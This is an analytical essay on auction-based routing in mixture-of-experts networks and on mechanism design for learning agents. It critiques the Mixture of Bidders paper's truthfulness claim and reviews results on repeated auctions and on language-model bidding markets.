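| Premise | Fixed formula | Shared loss | Own payoff |
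|---|---|---|---|
| The valuation exists beforehand | Only if we call the formula's output a valuation | No | In some tasks |
| The bidder minds paying | No | No | Yes |
| The bid could be different | No | Yes, through training | Yes, through training |
| The bid is best for the bidder | No such aim | Training favours whatever lowers the shared loss | Roughly, after enough training |
| Winning leaves later valuations alone | Not if the winner then trains | No | In some tasks |

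### Obedient and strategic participants

Most algorithms need none of these premises. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001), Nisan and Ronen point out that designers usually assume that computers "will act as instructed", apart from faulty or malicious ones. The assumption is risky on the internet, where computers belong to people with different interests. Nisan and Ronen therefore study participants that each act to maximise their own utility function, and they add payments that make it worthwhile to follow the algorithm. *Distributed algorithmic mechanism design* (2007) calls nodes *obedient* if they simply follow their program and *strategic* if they follow it only when they gain by doing so.

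*Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) gives an example of why the difference matters for prices. Two players divide one unit of a resource. A player with share z has a cost of (z − 1)², so each would like the whole unit. A coordinator announces a price, each player asks for the share that minimises its cost plus its payment, and the coordinator adjusts the price until the requests add up to one.

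If both players follow these instructions, each gets half at a price of 1, and each player's cost plus payment is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If the first player instead asks for only a third, whatever the price, the price settles at 2/3 and the first player's total falls to 0.44 + 0.22 = 0.67. This leaves the group worse off, because the two players' costs without payments now add up to 0.56 instead of 0.50.

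This procedure is closely related to the one that adjusts the biases of busy experts. It finds the best division when every player follows its instructions, as happens in a mixture-of-experts layer because one program computes every score and price. Results about duality and the best assignment therefore apply to components. Results about incentives instead concern whether a participant could gain by departing from its instructions, which an expert's matrices can't do.

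*Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (Hirvonen and Ranjbaran, 2026) shows how much harder the problem becomes when participants are strategic. In its *trusted* setting, participants report their own valuations and a separate system runs the algorithm. Many algorithms can be made truthful in this setting with suitable payments. In another setting, the participants run the algorithm themselves and pass messages to each other, and a large class of algorithms that depend on relayed information has no incentive-compatible version. Designers of an ordinary neural network avoid the difficulties of both settings because they don't need the components to report anything.

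### Mixture of Bidders

*MoB* (Mixture of Bidders; Vyas, 2025) claims a truthfulness guarantee for experts. The system is meant for *continual learning*, in which a network learns several tasks one after another and often loses earlier skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Vyas argues that a learned router (or *gate*) has the same problem. Even if an expert can still recognise the digits it learned first, the router may no longer send them to it.

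MoB replaces the router with an auction for each batch of training data. The lowest bid wins, and only the winner trains on the batch. Each expert's bid is:

bid = α × loss on the batch + β × λ × sum of the expert's Fisher values

A weight's *Fisher value* measures how sensitive the expert's predictions are to that weight. It is the average squared slope of the label's log-probability as the weight changes. A high total means that the expert has learned a lot that needs protecting. The designer chooses α, β and λ. During training, an extra penalty also limits changes to the winner's important weights.

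Suppose expert A has learned to recognise 0s and 1s, expert B has learned nothing, and the second term is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. With α at 1, the bids might be:

| Batch | A's bid | B's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0s and 1s | 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 | 2.30 + 0 = 2.30 | A |
| 2s and 3s | 6.00 + 0.5 = 6.50 | 2.30 + 0 = 2.30 | B |

B's loss of 2.30 is the loss of an expert that gives all ten digits equal probability. A's loss is higher than that on 2s and 3s because it classifies them as 0s and 1s with high confidence.

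The second term is the same for every batch and changes only when the program recalculates the Fisher values, although Vyas describes it as the damage that training on the current batch would do to what the expert has already learned. It is a fixed handicap for experts that have already learned a lot, much like the price on a busy expert. If the term were 2.5 for A, B would win the 0s and 1s too, even though A already recognises them.

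### Results on Split-MNIST

Vyas tested MoB on Split-MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, learned one after another. MoB had four experts, each a small image-recognition network. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without protection | 19.80% | 0.998 |
| Experts with a learned gate | 19.54% | 0.993 |
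| One network with protected weights | 27.96% | 0.858 |
| Experts with random assignment | 46.24% | 0.119 |
| MoB | 88.77% | 0.119 |

A system that remembers only the last of five equal tasks scores about 20%, so the learned gate preserved almost nothing from the earlier tasks. The accuracy figures don't show whether the gate forgot where to send the earlier digits, which Vyas takes them to prove, or the experts behind the gate forgot the digits themselves. An experimenter could find out by sending each test image to every expert and checking whether any still recognises it.

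The comparison with random assignment is more informative. Both systems have several experts and scored the same on forgetting, but MoB was 42 points more accurate, so its advantage probably comes from giving each expert a consistent set of digits to learn rather than from better protection of old knowledge. Some experts specialised. In one run, a single expert won 39.8% of the batches, mostly from later tasks.

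Vyas reports over 99% accuracy on the first, third and fourth tasks. If these figures are averages over the same runs, the other two tasks can average only about 73%. One possible reason is that five tasks share four experts, so at least one expert has to learn digits from more than one task.

These results support routing data by the experts' measured losses. They don't show that the experts needed incentives to report those losses honestly.

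### A payment that changes nothing

In an auction for work, the winner takes on a cost and should receive money. Nisan and Ronen's version gives each task to the participant with the lowest reported cost and pays that participant the second-lowest reported cost. If the costs are 2 and 5, the winner receives 5 and gains 3. Vyas writes that the winner pays the second-lowest bid, although the proof treats this amount as income. If the winner paid 5 on top of its cost of 2, it would lose 7, so it would do better to bid above 5 and lose the auction.

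Reversing the payment would make the theorem correct, but the theorem would still give no information about these experts. The formula sets every bid, and Vyas defines an expert's "true cost" as the output of the same formula, so the bids are truthful by definition under any payment rule.

The payment also plays no part in training. The published algorithm calculates the bids, selects the lowest and trains the winner without calculating a payment, and the training loss doesn't include one. Without the payment rule, the same experts would win the same batches, their weights would change in the same way and the accuracy would still be 88.77%. By contrast, when Chang and colleagues changed the payment rule in their *Chain* task, the modules learned different bids.

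Each expert in MoB has its own loss, because it trains only on the batches it wins. In that sense, MoB's experts are more independent than those in an ordinary language model. But the loss measures prediction errors and changes to important weights. Training on it improves an expert's predictions and, as a side effect, lowers its later bids.

An extension of MoB has what Vyas calls "autonomous self-monitoring" experts. The program divides the standard deviation of each expert's recent losses by their mean and recalculates the expert's Fisher values when this ratio falls below a threshold. This removes the need to tell the system when one task ends and the next begins, but the rule is still fixed and gives the expert no choice over its bid.

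### Winning changes the next auction

Even strategic experts would have a reason to misreport their costs in MoB, because the expert that wins a batch trains on it, which lowers its later costs. Suppose processing a batch costs expert A 2.0 and expert B 2.1, and the winner receives the second-lowest bid. If both bid truthfully, A wins and training lowers its cost further, so B earns nothing in this auction or the next.

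B can do better by bidding 1.9. It wins, receives 2.0 and loses 0.1. If the practice lowers its cost on similar batches to 1.6, it can bid its true cost in the next auction, receive 2.0 again and gain 0.4. Bidding below cost in the first auction therefore earns B a net 0.3 over the two auctions. Vyas states the theorem for one batch at a time, and it doesn't extend to the whole of training.

Economists have mechanisms for markets that keep changing between auctions and never restart. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) studies one of them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism generalises the second-price auction by charging participants for the harm they do to others, and the dynamic version also charges for harm in later rounds. The paper proves that the dynamic version is truthful and gives a method for learning the right payments,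 which eventually makes truthful bidding approximately optimal.

The drawback is that the seller has to evaluate policies it never carries out. For MoB, this would mean estimating how all the other experts would have developed without the winner. That would take a lot of computation and serve no purpose for experts that can't misreport their bids.

### Choosing an expert without the label

MoB's bids have a more practical problem because an expert's loss depends on the correct label, which is available during training but not once the system is in use. Vyas does not specify how the system chooses an expert for a test image.

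Whether the evaluation uses the label matters for the main result. Suppose the image is a 7. One expert gives "7" a probability of 0.9, while another, trained on 0s and 1s, gives "1" a probability of 0.95. If the evaluation uses the label, the first expert's loss is 0.11 and it will probably win. If the system instead picks the more confident expert, it answers "1".

Using labels at test time would inflate the accuracy, because the system would tend to pick whichever expert was right. Until we know the rule for choosing the expert at test time, we can't treat 88.77% as the accuracy a user would get. A designer could train another network to choose the expert from the image alone, but that network would be a learned gate, which MoB was supposed to make unnecessary.

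Lewis and colleagues used an auction to route data to experts in 2021, before MoB, which Vyas believes is the first system to do so. They did not claim that the auction made experts bid truthfully.

### Payments under a shared loss

We can treat the scores in an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer as bids. Unlike MoB's fixed formula, these scores change during training, but training changes them to lower the shared loss, so there is no conflict of interest for a payment to resolve.

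Adding payments to the shared loss would push down the losing expert's score. Suppose the winning expert has a score of 2, the runner-up has a score of 1, and an engineer adds 0.01 times the second-highest score to the loss as the winner's payment. Gradient descent can lower this term by lowering the runner-up's score, whereas a self-interested bidder would not lower a bid to save a rival money. If the payment instead counted as a cost to one expert and income to another, the two amounts would cancel in the total and have no effect.

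### Modules that learn from their own payoffs

Payments do affect modules trained to raise their own utility, as in the cloned Vickrey society. Whether these modules learn to bid truthfully depends on the feedback they get. Suppose a module values winning at 0.8 and its only rival always bids 0.5. The module gains 0.3 with any bid above 0.5, so the feedback doesn't favor 0.8 over other bids in that range.

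Varying the rival's bid changes this. The table shows the module's utility when its rival bids 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often.

| Module's bid | Rival bids 0.3 | Rival bids 0.7 | Rival bids 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.167 |

A bid of 0.60 misses a profitable win and a bid of 0.95 causes a loss, so the module can now learn that 0.80 is better than either.

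Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, prove that bidders using *mean-based* learning methods, which rarely pick bids that have done clearly worse so far, come to bid their true valuations with high probability. The result assumes that each bidder gets a new random valuation in every round and that all bidders start with a long enough period of random bidding. It also requires every possible value to have at least some minimum probability of being the highest valuation among a bidder's rivals, so that the bidder meets rivals against whom it does worse by bidding below or above its true valuation.

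The result is different when valuations stay the same. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) simulated two bidders with valuations of 1 and 0.5 in millions of second-price auctions. Both used *multiplicative weights*, a method that makes a bid more likely the more it would have earned in past rounds. After a short initial phase, the first bidder always won. Its bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, because they all earned the same. The second bidder lost with every bid up to 0.5, so bidding its true valuation earned no more than bidding less. Its bids spread below 0.5, and the winner paid about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid under truthful bidding.

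The item still went to the bidder that valued it most. The low price would matter in a system that also uses prices to pass rewards back to earlier modules. If the winner pays the previous module 0.27 instead of 0.5, that module will undervalue the step it took.

Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference from the earlier result to its long phase of random bidding. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, attribute it to the changing valuations. Feng and colleagues assume both conditions, so their theorem doesn't show which matters more. In either case, a losing bidder needs to experience some rounds in which its bid affects the outcome.

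Aggarwal and colleagues also show that learning speed matters. When two bidders use multiplicative weights, the lower-value bidder ends up bidding below its valuation on average if the higher-value bidder learns at least as fast. If the lower-value bidder learns strictly faster, it learns to bid its true valuation in a second-price auction. A likely reason is that it gets most of its useful feedback in early rounds, before the higher-value bidder has learned to win every time. If two modules shared one learning rate, the lower-value module would therefore bid below its valuation on average.

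Their remedy is to add randomness to the auction. For example, an auctioneer could run a second-price auction in 90% of rounds. In the other 10%, the auctioneer picks one of the two bidders at random, draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, and sells that bidder the item at that price if the bid is at least as high. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 but bids 0.6 misses the chance to buy at prices between 0.6 and 0.8, which costs her about 0.001 per round on average. Bidding 1 costs her the same amount because she sometimes buys at prices above 0.8. These losses are small, but they make bidding her true valuation strictly better than any other bid.

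Aggarwal and colleagues prove that bids converge to the true valuations in every auction with this strict property. They also show how to turn any truthful auction into an almost identical one that has the property. However, such auctions sometimes give the item to the wrong bidder. If the auctioneer keeps one set of rules for T rounds, the worst-case loss of revenue grows roughly as T to the power of ¾. If she starts with a randomised auction and later switches to a second-price auction, the loss grows only as the square root of T. For a million rounds, this gives about 32,000 and 1,000 respectively, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

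The random bids and random absences in Chang and colleagues' bandit task had a similar effect. They varied the bid that a module had to beat, so that it sometimes fell just above or below the module's valuation. This helps explain why the modules came close to bidding truthfully.

### Accuracy in place of truthfulness

Even if a component can't lie, its score can be wrong, so the useful property is the score's accuracy, meaning how well it predicts the result of choosing that component.

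Fradkin's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* describes an experiment that separates estimation error from strategic bidding. It used six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. For each of 93 programming tasks, every model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would need, and a program converted these estimates into a bid. The models could not shade their bids strategically, so any error in the bids came from the estimates.

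The models succeeded on 75% to 81% of tasks, but their average stated confidence ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini was the most overconfident, and its estimates of token use were typically about a fiftieth of the actual amount. Errors like these lead to very low bids, and Gemini won 84.6% of the auctions. If a buyer pays only for success, an attempt that costs $0.20 and succeeds 80% of the time breaks even at a price of $0.25. A break-even bid based on a fiftieth of that cost and a 93% chance of success would be less than half a cent.

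Telling each model about its past record made its estimates more realistic on average but did not raise the auction's profits, because a forecast can be right on average without helping to choose between bidders. Suppose each of two experts can solve half of all tasks, and they never solve the same ones. If both always forecast 50%, both are right on average, but their forecasts don't show which one to choose. To be useful for choosing, each expert's forecasts have to be higher on the tasks it can solve.

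In a further test with the same six models and 50 tasks, the market solved 23, while a single language model that read each task and picked a worker solved 27. The difference is small, but it does not support the idea that decentralised bids contain information a central router lacks.

Bidding can still be a useful way to collect information. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, language models submit plans for a task, and a central rule scores the plans by cost and expected value. Unlike a bare number, a plan contains details that the scorer can check. The system used its largest model 53% less and cut total costs by 35%, while solving more tasks on the first attempt.

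A researcher can apply the same standard inside a network by running every expert on a sample of tokens, measuring the loss each produces and checking whether the scores rank the experts correctly. In an indirect test of this kind on Phi-3.5-MoE, Lv and colleagues found that the experts' internal activity was a poor guide to which of them would do well. Making those experts pay for tokens would not have helped, because nothing in their training would have responded to the payment.

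MoB's scores are accurate during training because they include the expert's actual loss on the batch. At test time, the system needs a forecast of that loss, which designers can train directly by penalising its errors. Payments can also improve accuracy when modules have their own payoffs, because an overconfident module gets negative payoffs until training lowers its bid.

### Language models that bid for their owners

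Truthful-bidding results are much more relevant when language models act for people or companies. *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) considers two advertisers, an airline and a resort, whose models write a joint advertisement for holidays in Hawaii. Whether or not the models have preferences, each advertiser wants the text to feature its own business and would rather pay less.

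Their *token auction* chooses one token at a time. Each model supplies probabilities for the next token, and each advertiser supplies a bid. In their example, three models continue the phrase "Mechanism Design for":

| Model | Bid | Probability of "Large" | Probability of "Generative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

One way to combine the probabilities is to weight them by the bids. "Large" then gets (1 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.56, and "Generative" gets 0.44. Duetting and Zuo show that, under certain assumptions, any rule of this general kind has a version of second-price payments if a higher bid never moves the result away from what the bidder prefers.

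The paper assumes that advertisers may bid strategically but report their models' probabilities truthfully. It considers this realistic because it isn't obvious how a language model represents preferences over text. But an advertiser may still have a reason to misreport the probabilities. Suppose the owner of the first model wants the combined probability of "Large" to be as close as possible to 0.8. Reporting 1 instead of 0.8 would raise the combined probability from 0.56 to 0.60 at the same bid.

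Owners may also want to mislead their own bidding agents. In Kolumbus and Nisan's setting, each owner tells a learning agent what an item is worth to her, and the agent bids in a long series of second-price auctions. An owner who values the item at 0.4 and reports this truthfully always loses to a truthful rival who values it at 0.5. If she tells her agent that the item is worth 1, the agent learns to win every time at an average price of about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 per auction.

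First-price auctions reverse this result, even though they give human bidders a reason to bid below their valuations. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern, the higher-value bidder wins and pays close to the other's valuation. The owners then have almost nothing to gain by giving their agents false valuations.
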